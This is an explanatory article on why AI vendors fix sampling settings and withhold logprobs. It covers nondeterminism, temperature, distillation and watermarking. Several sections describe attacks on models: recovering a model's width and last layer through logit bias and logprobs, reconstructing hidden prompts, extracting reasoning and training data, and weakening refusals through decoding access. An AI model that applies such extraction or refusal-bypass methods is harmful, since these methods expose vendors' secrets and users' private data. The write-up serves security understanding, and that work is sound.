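Even at temperature 0, small rounding differences can change the text from one run to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains where these differences come from. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

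The same request can produce different logits mainly because the load on the server varies, according to the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. The logits therefore vary slightly with how many other people are using the service, and these differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Many engineers blamed chips that run calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this is rarely the reason.

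Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) gives a figure of 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Morph, which sells models for editing code, says that calculations designed to give the same result at any batch size made every output match but added about 34% overhead. Only whoever runs the server can make that change, so developers cannot get exact repeatability through a temperature setting.

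Temperature 0 still makes answers much more consistent. Suppose a model labels a complaint "billing" with probability 0.9 and "delivery" with probability 0.1. At temperature 0 it will answer "billing" practically every time, because the two probabilities are far apart. At temperature 1, two runs will agree only 82% of the time. A developer who can't set the temperature could run each case three times and take the majority label, which would be "billing" 97% of the time, but this triples the cost.

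Google advises developers who want more predictable output to put explicit rules in the system instructions, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A rule such as "late refunds count as billing" may push the 0.9 closer to 1, and it also settles what the right answer is. It won't help with cases the developer did not foresee.

### Do other settings damage reasoning?

Google makes the clearest vendor case for limiting developers' control over sampling. Its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes the model's reasoning as "optimized for the default setting" and warns that the model may loop at temperatures below 1. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, and told developers that future generations of Gemini would reject them. According to Google Cloud, the model now "manages its own sampling for optimal results". Its checklists for moving to the Gemini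 4 models, including Argon, include removing all three settings.

A reasoning model may depend on its temperature because of how it is trained. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem at a fixed sampling setting, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The resulting probabilities suit that setting. At a lower temperature, the model will less often take an unlikely but useful step, such as going back to check its work.

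In extreme cases, a low temperature can trap a model in a loop. Suppose a model is repeating itself and, at temperature 1, has a 10% chance of breaking out on each repetition. Its chance of still being stuck after 20 repetitions is 12%. At temperature 0.5, the chance of breaking out on each repetition falls to 1.2%, and the chance of still being stuck after 20 rises to 78%. At temperature 0, it never breaks out unless something else in the text changes the probabilities. Long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to get stuck, so a temperature that was harmless for short answers could become a problem.

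Google's guides give no measurements to support the warning, however, and the outside evidence is thin. Lynchmark's *The Optimal Temperature for Gemini 3 Pro is 0.35* describes 231 automated coding tests across a range of temperatures. The best results clustered between 0 and 0.5, which contradicts Google's advice. But a temperature of 1.8 also got a perfect score while 0.6 did not, which suggests a lot of noise. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a developer complained that the model made many unwanted changes to code at temperature 1. Neither source is enough to overturn Google's advice, since temperature may affect long maths problems differently from short coding tasks.

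Results for older models don't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues found that post-training made a large Llama model less sensitive to its sampling settings, but they raised the temperature, and Google's warning is about lowering it. A proper test would run a current reasoning model on long problems at several temperatures, with enough attempts to separate any effect from chance. Google could publish such a test. Outsiders can run one on open-weight models, but not on Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting.

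The warning also doesn't explain the whole policy. It says nothing about temperatures above 1, which developers use for variety, or about top-p.

The phrase about the model managing its own sampling might refer to a better argument for vendor control, which is that a vendor can adjust the sampler at each token, using information from inside the model, to allow more variety in a metaphor than in a sum. *Beyond Temperature* reports a large improvement on maths from this approach. If Google does something similar, a single temperature chosen by the developer would probably make the output worse. But Google doesn't explain how Gemini's sampling works, so developers can't tell whether it does.

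### Could a prompt do the same job?

In *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a forum post, a developer lists uses that suffer from the loss of these settings, including customer service, advertising copy, code generation and dialogue for characters in games. The developer wrongly claims that every major competitor still offers full control, since Claude Opus 4.8 rejects non-default settings. The examples still show that developers were using temperature for several different purposes.

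For controlling style, a prompt is usually a better tool than temperature. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely words more likely, including incorrect ones, while a developer can prompt for playful copy that stays accurate. Contrary to the post's claim, temperature 0 never guaranteed reproducible output for coding tools. It did make their output more consistent, and prompts are a poor way to get that consistency.

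Games and advertising tests need controlled randomness, and developers can supply some of it themselves. A game could pick a character's mood at random from a list of 50 and put it in the prompt. This gives the designer more control over the result than a temperature setting would, but someone has to write the list, and the model may still repeat the same phrases across moods.

### The cost of sampling from a distance

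A vendor could satisfy nearly every demand for control by sending all the logits and letting the developer's computer pick each token, but this would be slow. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, a 1,000-token reply would require 400 megabytes, about 100,000 times as much as the text itself. The table compares this with sending shorter lists, which need about four extra bytes per entry to identify the token.

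| Data sent at each step | Per token | 1,000-token reply | 20,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 logits | 120 bytes | 120 KB | 2.4 MB |
| Top 1,000 logits | 6 KB | 6 MB | 120 MB |
| All 200,000 logits | 400 KB | 400 MB | 8 GB |

Shorter lists keep the data manageable, and 1,000 tokens would be enough for most sampling rules. The delay is harder to avoid because the model can't start on the next token until it receives the developer's choice, so every token requires a round trip over the network. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, this adds 50 seconds to a 1,000-token reply and about 17 minutes to 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Meanwhile, the vendor has to keep the conversation in the memory of an expensive chip that could be serving someone else.

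The training step in Plugin involves no wait between tokens, because the text already exists and the vendor can process a whole document at once. But a million tokens of company text would produce 400 gigabytes of logits.

Most of the control that developers have lost doesn't require streaming logits to them. A temperature, a top-p or a min-p threshold is a single number sent with the request, and the vendor's own sampler can apply it with almost no extra computation. Bandwidth and delay are good reasons for a vendor not to stream every logit to every customer, but they don't explain why it would refuse to let developers set a temperature. They do matter for methods like Plugin, which need a new calculation at every token, though running the developer's code on the vendor's servers would remove most of the delay.

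## What do exposed probabilities reveal about the model and its data?

Outsiders can use token probabilities to learn things vendors want to keep secret, which is a better reason than bandwidth for withholding them. Researchers have used them to measure the width of commercial models, copy one layer from each of two models, and reconstruct hidden prompts. A competitor can also use the probabilities to train an imitation on less data. But the largest copying campaigns that vendors reported in 2026 seem to have relied on text, which any API has to return.

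### Why logits disclose a model's width

A model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. Its last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, a large table of learned numbers, to get the logits. With $h$ for the hidden vector, $W$ for the matrix and $u$ for the logits:

$$u = Wh$$

The length of the hidden vector is the model's width, and it is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Its 32,000 logits are all computed from 4,096 numbers, so they can't all vary independently.

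A toy model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The first logit equals the first number, the second logit equals the second number, and the third logit is always their sum.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 |
| B | 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| C | 3, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |

These three logits always fall on a plane in three-dimensional space, whereas three logits that varied freely could fall anywhere in that space. The logits for C, for example, are those for A plus those for B. Someone who saw only the logits would soon notice that the third can be predicted from the other two and conclude that the model's width is two.

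The same reasoning works for full-size models. Once an outsider has as many independent sets of logits as the model's width, every new set is a weighted sum of the old ones, so the maximum number of independent sets gives the width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Their estimates were within one of the true width for five models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

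Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that logprobs disclose the width almost as well as logits do. At each step, turning logits into logprobs subtracts the same constant from all of them, which removes one number's worth of information. This would hide the pattern completely in the toy model, because the gaps between its three logits can take any values, but it makes no practical difference with a vocabulary of 32,000.

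Width is a rough guide to a model's size. LLaMA 7B and Pythia-6.9B, another open-weight model, both have a width of 4,096 and about 7 billion parameters. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide as LLaMA 7B but has about nine times as many parameters, because wider models usually have more layers too.

The logits also reveal most of the matrix, but part of it stays ambiguous. The toy model's hidden vector could instead hold the sum of the two numbers, followed by the second number. A different matrix would then produce exactly the same logits, and no outsider could tell which matrix the model uses. For LLaMA 7B, this ambiguity leaves about 17 million of the matrix's 131 million numbers unknown.

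### What researchers took from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit, but OpenAI and Google let callers combine logprobs with a logit bias, which was enough to reconstruct them all. The researchers tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that the hidden-layer width they inferred for each was correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the layer |
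|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

They extracted the last layer of ada and babbage, two small and outdated models, and then deleted the data. They only estimated the cost of extracting it from the other three models, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

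Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096, at a cost of less than $1,000. If the model had the same proportions as LLaMA 7B, it would have had about 7 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's 175 billion. This parameter count is only a guess, because some designs have many more parameters at the same width.

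Carlini and colleagues copied only the last layer, which holds about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B. They saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, which do more than multiply by a matrix, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had copied. A competitor would mainly learn roughly how large the model is, which gives some idea of what it costs to run.

### How OpenAI and Google responded

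Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this. The simplest was to remove logit bias, but developers use it to control a model's output and to imitate the effect of further training. A milder option was to let developers use logit bias or logprobs, but not both in the same request. OpenAI had applied a similar rule to echo and logprobs in 2023.

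Preventing callers from using logit biases and logprobs together makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not stop it. A caller who can add biases can still infer the logits by changing the biases and observing which token the model outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 with an older method that did not need them. Both amounts are small for a company that trains its own models.

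Logit bias was therefore the more important leak. All of Carlini and colleagues' attacks on commercial models needed it, so a vendor could have protected its last layer by removing logit bias and keeping the top few logprobs. OpenAI's reasoning models reject both, which is more than blocking this attack requires. Carlini and colleagues also warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits over many requests. That could be a reason for vendors to fix those settings, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not cited it.

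Finlayson and colleagues would rather vendors left the leak open, because customers could use it to check which model a vendor is really serving.

### Leaks through rounding

Logprobs can also reveal the numerical precision a vendor uses to store logits. Lower precision is cheaper to run but can make a model slightly worse, and vendors rarely say which precision they use. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a single API response was enough to identify it (*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, 2026).

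Suppose a computer could store logits only in multiples of 0.25, and a model gave three tokens logits of 2, 1.25 and 0.5. Their logprobs would be about −0.53, −1.28 and −2.03. Adding the same constant (about 2.53) to all three turns them back into multiples of 0.25. With 20 logprobs, such a constant is very unlikely to exist by chance, so finding one reveals how coarsely the original logits were stored.

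Using this method, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 had 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had logits in a 16-bit format called BF16. The rest of a model may run at a different precision, since a vendor can vary precision between layers. Knowing the logit format would help a competitor little, but it might be more useful to a customer who suspects that a vendor has quietly switched to a cheaper version.

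An API that returns no probabilities can still leak logits if it accepts a logit bias. Logprobs show only the differences between logits, not their overall level, and in exact arithmetic biases couldn't reveal that level either. But computers round, and the gap between neighbouring numbers they can store doubles at each power of two. A logit that a bias pushes past 32 is therefore rounded more coarsely than one just below 32, and this change in rounding can reveal the overall level.

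*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) shows how adding biases to logits in floating point can distinguish two sets of logits that give identical probabilities. If one model gives two tokens logits of 30 and 28, and another gives 29.875 and 27.875, the gap is the same, but certain biases make the two models pick different tokens. Chen and Gong can recover two logits exactly in at most 52 requests if the API always picks the highest-scoring token, its calculations don't vary between requests, and the caller knows roughly what range the logits fall in.

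The researchers tested the method on their own servers, using three common programs for running open-weight models. With each program, it recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts, using about 119 requests per prompt on average. They also recovered the last layer of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 and a width of 64. That layer has fewer than 33,000 numbers, but recovering it took about 1.4 million chosen tokens, and a full-size model would take far more.

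Commercial services may be harder to attack this way because an attacker can't hold the batch size constant there. When Chen and Gong changed the batch size, the logits they recovered changed for 15 of 16 prompts. The leak also seems easy to fix. In their tests, the differences disappeared when the software subtracted the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias.

### What probabilities teach another model

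Distillation lets a competitor acquire a model's abilities without copying any of its layers, by training a student model to imitate the teacher model's outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes this as a cheap way to pass skills from large models to smaller ones. Vendors routinely distill their own models but object when competitors do it without permission.

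The student can train on the teacher's text or on its probabilities. With $p_i$ for the teacher's probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ for the student's, training on the full distribution gives a penalty at each step of

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i.$$

Training on text instead gives a penalty of $-\ln q_y$, where $y$ is the single token the teacher's sampler picked. If the sampler uses the teacher's own probabilities, this penalty equals the first on average. With enough text, the student therefore learns the same thing as it would from the probabilities, but the training signal is noisier.

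In the earlier weather example, the model gave "grey" a probability of 0.67, "windy" 0.24 and "bright" 0.09. A student model trained on one sampled "grey" learns to make "grey" more likely, but not how "windy" compares with "bright". The full distribution gives it all three probabilities. Estimating the 0.24 from samples with a standard error of two percentage points would take about 460 draws at the same step. In practice, a student also learns from millions of similar steps, so it needs fewer draws at each one, but probabilities still let it learn from fewer examples.

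Fixing the sampler does nothing to stop this. Claude's fixed settings, for example, make its text a nearly fair sample of its probabilities.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed that a model can learn from much less data if it is trained on another model's probabilities. Their first model, trained to classify short stretches of speech, got 58.9% of the test examples right. A second model, trained on only 3% of the data, got 44.5%. A third, trained on the same 3% but with the first model's probabilities in place of the correct labels, got 57.0%. The probabilities contained much of what the first model had learned from the other 97%.

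### Training on the student's own text

A student model trained only on its teacher's text seldom learns to recover from its own mistakes, because the teacher makes different ones. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the text and the teacher score every token. Suppose the student gives "bright" a probability of 0.50 and samples it, while the teacher gives it 0.09. The two logprobs differ by 1.71, and training makes the student less likely to generate "bright" in that position.

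This method needs the teacher's probability for each token the student chooses, even those outside the teacher's top 20. The most important permission is therefore scoring supplied text, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer on their current models. GPT-6 Luna returns top logprobs for its own replies, which would make ordinary distillation more efficient but are a poor substitute for scores on the student's text. A competitor with access only to text could have the teacher grade the student's work, but this gives one judgement per answer instead of a probability for each token.

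Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares some of these methods. Alibaba first trained Qwen3-8B on text from larger Qwen models, and the student scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME maths contest. On-policy distillation with a larger model's logits then raised the score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and took about ten times as much computing time. The distillation stage also gave the student more training and let it work from its own text, so the 19-point gain is not due to probabilities alone.

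DeepSeek got strong results by training student models on text alone, although it owned the teacher model and could have used every logit. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training several open-weight models on about 800,000 examples generated with the reasoning model R1. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the same contest, close to Qwen3-8B's result from text. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of that size trained by reinforcement learning.

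A competitor would also find logits harder to use than Alibaba did. Alibaba's teacher and student models split text into the same tokens, so their probabilities matched up one to one. A competitor's model usually has a different vocabulary, and converting probabilities from one vocabulary to the other loses some information.

### What the 2026 copying campaigns collected

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Claude's API returns no logprobs, so everything these companies took from it must have been text.

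Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers and grade work against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax collected examples of coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. According to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article about the report, Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and linked 151 million of them to Alibaba. The main target was Claude's reasoning, which a competitor can use as training text for a smaller model.

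Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the summary users normally see. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. The report says distillation usually means training a student model on the teacher's responses, and it does not mention logprobs.

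The evidence about OpenAI is less clear. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". "Outputs" could include logprobs, which OpenAI offered on several models at the time.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI list the models that they say Chinese companies copied. The list includes GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which returned logprobs, so some companies may have collected them. It also includes GPT-5 and several Claude models, which did not return logprobs. The agencies emphasise reasoning text and estimate that the companies collected billions of tokens in total. Some details of the advisory look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 by mid-2025 to train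 R1 and another model, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1's release.

Others dispute the accusations themselves. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, the technology researcher Tian Feng calls distillation common practice and says Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors. He objects to Anthropic's motive and to calling the practice theft, but he does not suggest that the companies needed logprobs.

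### How much does hiding logprobs protect?

Claude had never offered logprobs, which did not prevent the campaigns against it but may have made them less effective. Alibaba's results with Qwen3 suggest that a competitor would have gained more from each exchange if it could have used Claude to score text from its own model.

Probabilities could also make copying harder to detect. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. If logprobs let a competitor learn as much from a tenth of the exchanges, MiniMax would have needed 1.3 million instead of 13 million, and those would be easier to hide among ordinary traffic. Nobody has measured how much logprobs would reduce the number of exchanges needed to copy a current model. Even so, this is a better argument for withholding logprobs than the risk of someone stealing a single layer, and it applies most strongly to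 letting customers score supplied text in bulk.

Vendors have put much of their recent effort into protecting text. Anthropic now has a refusal category for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and says it sees few false alarms. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the API leaves out the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. The US agencies advise vendors to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. This could slow a copier down, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

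Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that copiers can also avoid the vendor's API by buying other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct attack. These conversations normally contain only text, so a vendor's limits on logprobs would not affect this kind of copying.

### Recovering hidden prompts

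The probabilities at each step also carry information about earlier text, including text the user can't see. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions before the conversation starts. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot not to mention a sale in May. The chatbot will greet a customer with "Hello" either way, but the instruction slightly changes the probabilities of "May", "sale" and thousands of other tokens. A user can combine these probabilities to identify the instruction.

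In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct a prompt from a single next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The second model recovered 27% of prompts exactly when given distributions from Llama-2 7B, an open-weight model.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts using the probabilities from several generation steps instead of one. Each step produces tens of thousands of probabilities, which would have been unwieldy as input. But the logits depend on a much shorter hidden vector, so the researchers could compress each distribution to about that length without losing information. In one test, the share of prompts they recovered exactly rose from 17% to 60%.

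Similarly, *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top logits of models that take images can reveal details of a picture unrelated to the user's question. For example, a person in the background might affect the probabilities even if the question is about a car.

These leaks are a problem only when the person who sees the probabilities didn't supply the prompt or image. A developer who calls an API directly usually wrote the prompt, and learns nothing new by recovering it. The developer can prevent leaks to users by keeping the probabilities on their own server. The argument for the vendor withholding probabilities is stronger when the vendor adds its own hidden instructions, but it applies only to services where those instructions are worth protecting.

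Withholding probabilities doesn't keep a prompt secret. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports that simple text requests often got models to reveal their hidden instructions. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) describes training a model to reconstruct the prompt from replies to ordinary requests, without using logits. A company should not put a password or a customer's details in a hidden prompt, even if the API returns only text.

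### Was a text in the training data?

A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so an outsider who can get its probabilities for a document might be able to tell whether the vendor trained on that document. An author could use such a test to check whether a company had used their book. Someone else could use it to find out whether a person's medical record was in the training data.

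A high probability isn't enough to show that a model was trained on a text, because a dull sentence is easy to predict even if it wasn't in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi et al., 2023) instead uses the average logprob of a text's least probable tokens. For example, the two least probable tokens in a ten-token sentence might have logprobs of −2 and −3, an average of −2.5, while those in a similar sentence have −7 and −9, an average of −8. The first sentence has no very improbable tokens, which is some evidence that the model was trained on it.

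Token probabilities usually give only weak evidence of whether a document was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods of detecting training documents on open-weight models whose training data is public, and most did barely better than guessing. Vendors train on enormous amounts of text and may show the model each document only once or a few times, which has little effect on the probabilities it gives that document. Many new documents also share long phrases with old ones, so it isn't always clear what counts as unseen.

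Duan and colleagues also explain why some earlier results looked better. Texts outside the training data were often newer than those in it, so a test could succeed by detecting differences in date and topic. Such a test would be a poor basis for a lawsuit and a fairly weak threat to privacy, except where a text appeared many times in the training data.

The more serious leak of training data came from text alone. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to reproduce word for word more than 10,000 distinct passages from its training data, for about $200. They confirmed the passages by matching them against a large collection of internet text, and some contained people's contact details. At the time, OpenAI's API for ChatGPT's model returned no logprobs. A long word-for-word match is much stronger evidence that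 a passage was in the training data than a suspiciously high probability, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a match by chance.

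## Does vendor control of sampling prevent misuse or make text traceable?

A vendor that runs every request through one fixed sampler can test the model in exactly the form its customers use. It can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the random choice of words so that software can later recognise the text. Safety testing is a modest reason to fix settings such as temperature, and a stronger reason to withhold the full set of logits. Watermarking requires the vendor to make the random choice, but developers can still adjust the probabilities beforehand.

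### The misuse argument

Post-training makes a model very likely, but not certain, to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time still complies about once in 1,000 runs, and the sampler affects how often this happens. Research has found that access to decoding, the step where the sampler picks tokens, can weaken refusals.

A safety test measures the refusal rate at particular settings. If a model refuses all 3,000 harmful requests in a test, the vendor can be fairly confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 requests at those settings, because a model that failed that often would have only a 5% chance of refusing them all. But if developers can choose among five temperatures, four values of top-p and three of top-k, there are 60 combinations, and testing each one as thoroughly would take 180,000 runs. Logit bias allows far more combinations, since a vocabulary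 of 250,000 tokens has about 31 billion pairs of tokens that a developer could bias, even before counting the possible amounts.

If the vendor fixes the sampler, it can run all its tests on the one combination of model and sampling settings that customers use. The model may be no safer, but the vendor has better evidence about how it behaves. This argument applies only to controls that change the text, so it doesn't justify withholding the top logprobs.

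The count of 60 makes the argument about temperature look stronger than it is. A vendor could test the extremes and a few points between them, since behaviour probably changes gradually with temperature. Vendors also allow much larger sources of variation. Developers write their own prompts and system instructions, which no vendor can test exhaustively, and choose among as many as five effort levels, which multiply the number of tests just as temperatures do. Access to logit bias is harder to defend, because a vendor would learn little about billions of combinations from testing a few extreme cases.

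None of the three large vendors gives misuse as its reason for fixing the sampler in its guides for developers.

### Filters, open models and honest developers

Vendors can supplement refusals with a separate filter that reads the request and the reply and blocks anything harmful, at any temperature. Anthropic says Claude's refusals can arrive before any output or partway through a reply, which suggests that some checks run while the model is writing.

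A filter reduces the harm from weaker refusals but does not eliminate it. Suppose a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and a filter misses one harmful reply in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, one harmful request in 100,000 produces a harmful reply that reaches the user. If changing the settings made the model comply ten times as often, the figure would rise to one in 10,000.

Filtering is harder when an API returns logits, because the developer's computer picks each token and the vendor has no finished reply to check. The vendor can check the text so far, since the developer sends back the chosen tokens when requesting the next set of logits, but it can't control what the developer does with the probabilities it has already sent. This is a serious objection to selling every logit to anonymous customers, but not to offering a temperature setting, because the vendor's sampler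 still produces the text in that case.

Vendors can also act against accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a company that resells Claude identify which of its customers sent each request. Anthropic can then ban that customer instead of the whole company, and such bans work equally well at any temperature.

Anyone who wants full control of sampling can also download an open-weight model and run it without a vendor's filter. Restricting sampling on a closed model can therefore prevent only misuse that the closed model can help with and open ones can't. That could justify fixing the sampler on a vendor's strongest model, but it is a poor reason to do so on a small one. Anthropic restricts sampling settings on both Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, its model for cheap, high-volume work.

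Removing sampling controls mostly affects honest developers. If one customer in 10,000 would misuse a temperature setting, removing it also takes it away from the other 9,999, including a company that uses it to send the same complaint to the same department each time. Vendors can also use filters and ban accounts, so the risk of misuse alone doesn't justify removing temperature or top-p. It is a much more persuasive reason to withhold unrestricted logit bias and full logits.

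### One step of a watermark

A watermarking sampler calculates numbers from a secret key and the preceding few tokens instead of drawing them at random. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can calculate them again. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows pi could look at the moves afterwards and work out that they came from its digits.

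The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022. In December that year, Weights & Biases' *OpenAI To Watermark GPT Models, Mitigating Potential Misuse* reported that OpenAI was working on one. In Aaronson's scheme, the key gives each possible token $i$ a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. With $p_i$ for the token's probability, the sampler picks the token with the largest value of

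$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today is cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. The key assigns 0.5 to "grey" and 0.7 to "overcast". For "grey", 0.5 to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.32. For "overcast", 0.7 to the power 1/0.4 is about 0.41, so the sampler picks "overcast".

The key doesn't favour "overcast" in general, because different preceding words would give different numbers. "Grey" wins whenever the number for "overcast" is below $r^{2/3}$, where $r$ is the number for "grey". The number for "overcast" is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of this is also $r^{2/3}$. Averaging over every possible value of $r$ gives

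$$\int_0^1 r^{2/3}\,dr=\frac{1}{1+2/3}=0.6,$$

which is the probability the model gave "grey" in the first place. The same calculation works for any number of tokens. *TextSeal2* (2026) calls a watermark distortion-free if the next-token probabilities, averaged over all possible keys, equal the model's own. An older method, which raises the logits of a secret list of favoured tokens, is not distortion-free.

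To check a text, a detector calculates the keyed number for each token in it. In text written without the key, these numbers average 0.5. In marked text the average is higher, because a high number makes a token more likely to be chosen. A chosen token with probability $p$ has an average keyed number of $1/(1+p)$, so improbable choices raise the average more. The table covers the case where the model always chooses between two tokens. The last column gives the text length at which the average for marked text reaches a cut-off that would flag 1% of unmarked texts.

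| Probabilities of the two tokens | Average keyed number | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.661 | 18 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.565 | 110 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.507 | 8,300 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | No length is enough |

Facts and code are therefore hard to watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence saying that Isaac Newton's most famous work was called "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermarking key cannot affect the choice.

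Aaronson's scheme also always gives the same reply to the same prompt once the key is fixed, even though replies averaged over all keys match the model's probabilities. A user who resubmitted a prompt for a slogan would get the same slogan again. Vendors can reduce this repetition by varying the pseudorandom numbers between replies, or by using a method that leaves some of the choice to chance.

### SynthID-Text

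Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini apps since 2024, picks tokens by a knockout tournament. The key gives each token several bits, each 0 or 1. Raschka works through a small example with three:

| Token | Probability | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grey" | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "overcast" | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "gloomy" | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
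| "cloudy" | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sampler draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. Here it draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. In the first round, the candidate with the higher first bit advances, and the sampler breaks ties at random. Two copies of "grey", one "overcast" and one "cloudy" advance. The second round compares second bits. "Overcast" beats one "grey", and the other "grey" wins a random tie-break against "cloudy". In the final, "grey" beats "overcast" on the third bit.

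All eight candidates come from the model's own probabilities, and over all possible keys each is equally likely to win, so "Grey" still wins half the time on average. The detector adds up the bits of each word in a text. Unmarked words would average 1.5 out of 3, and marked words score higher. Raschka uses a cut-off of 2 and shows a seven-word sentence dropping from about 2.3 to 1.7 when two words are changed. A real detector would need a much longer text.

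Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of randomness. Google watermarked some of Gemini's live replies and found no significant difference in users' ratings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) tested Google's open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. For prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the sampler's random seed did. For code, it lowered correctness by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector did little better than chance on code.

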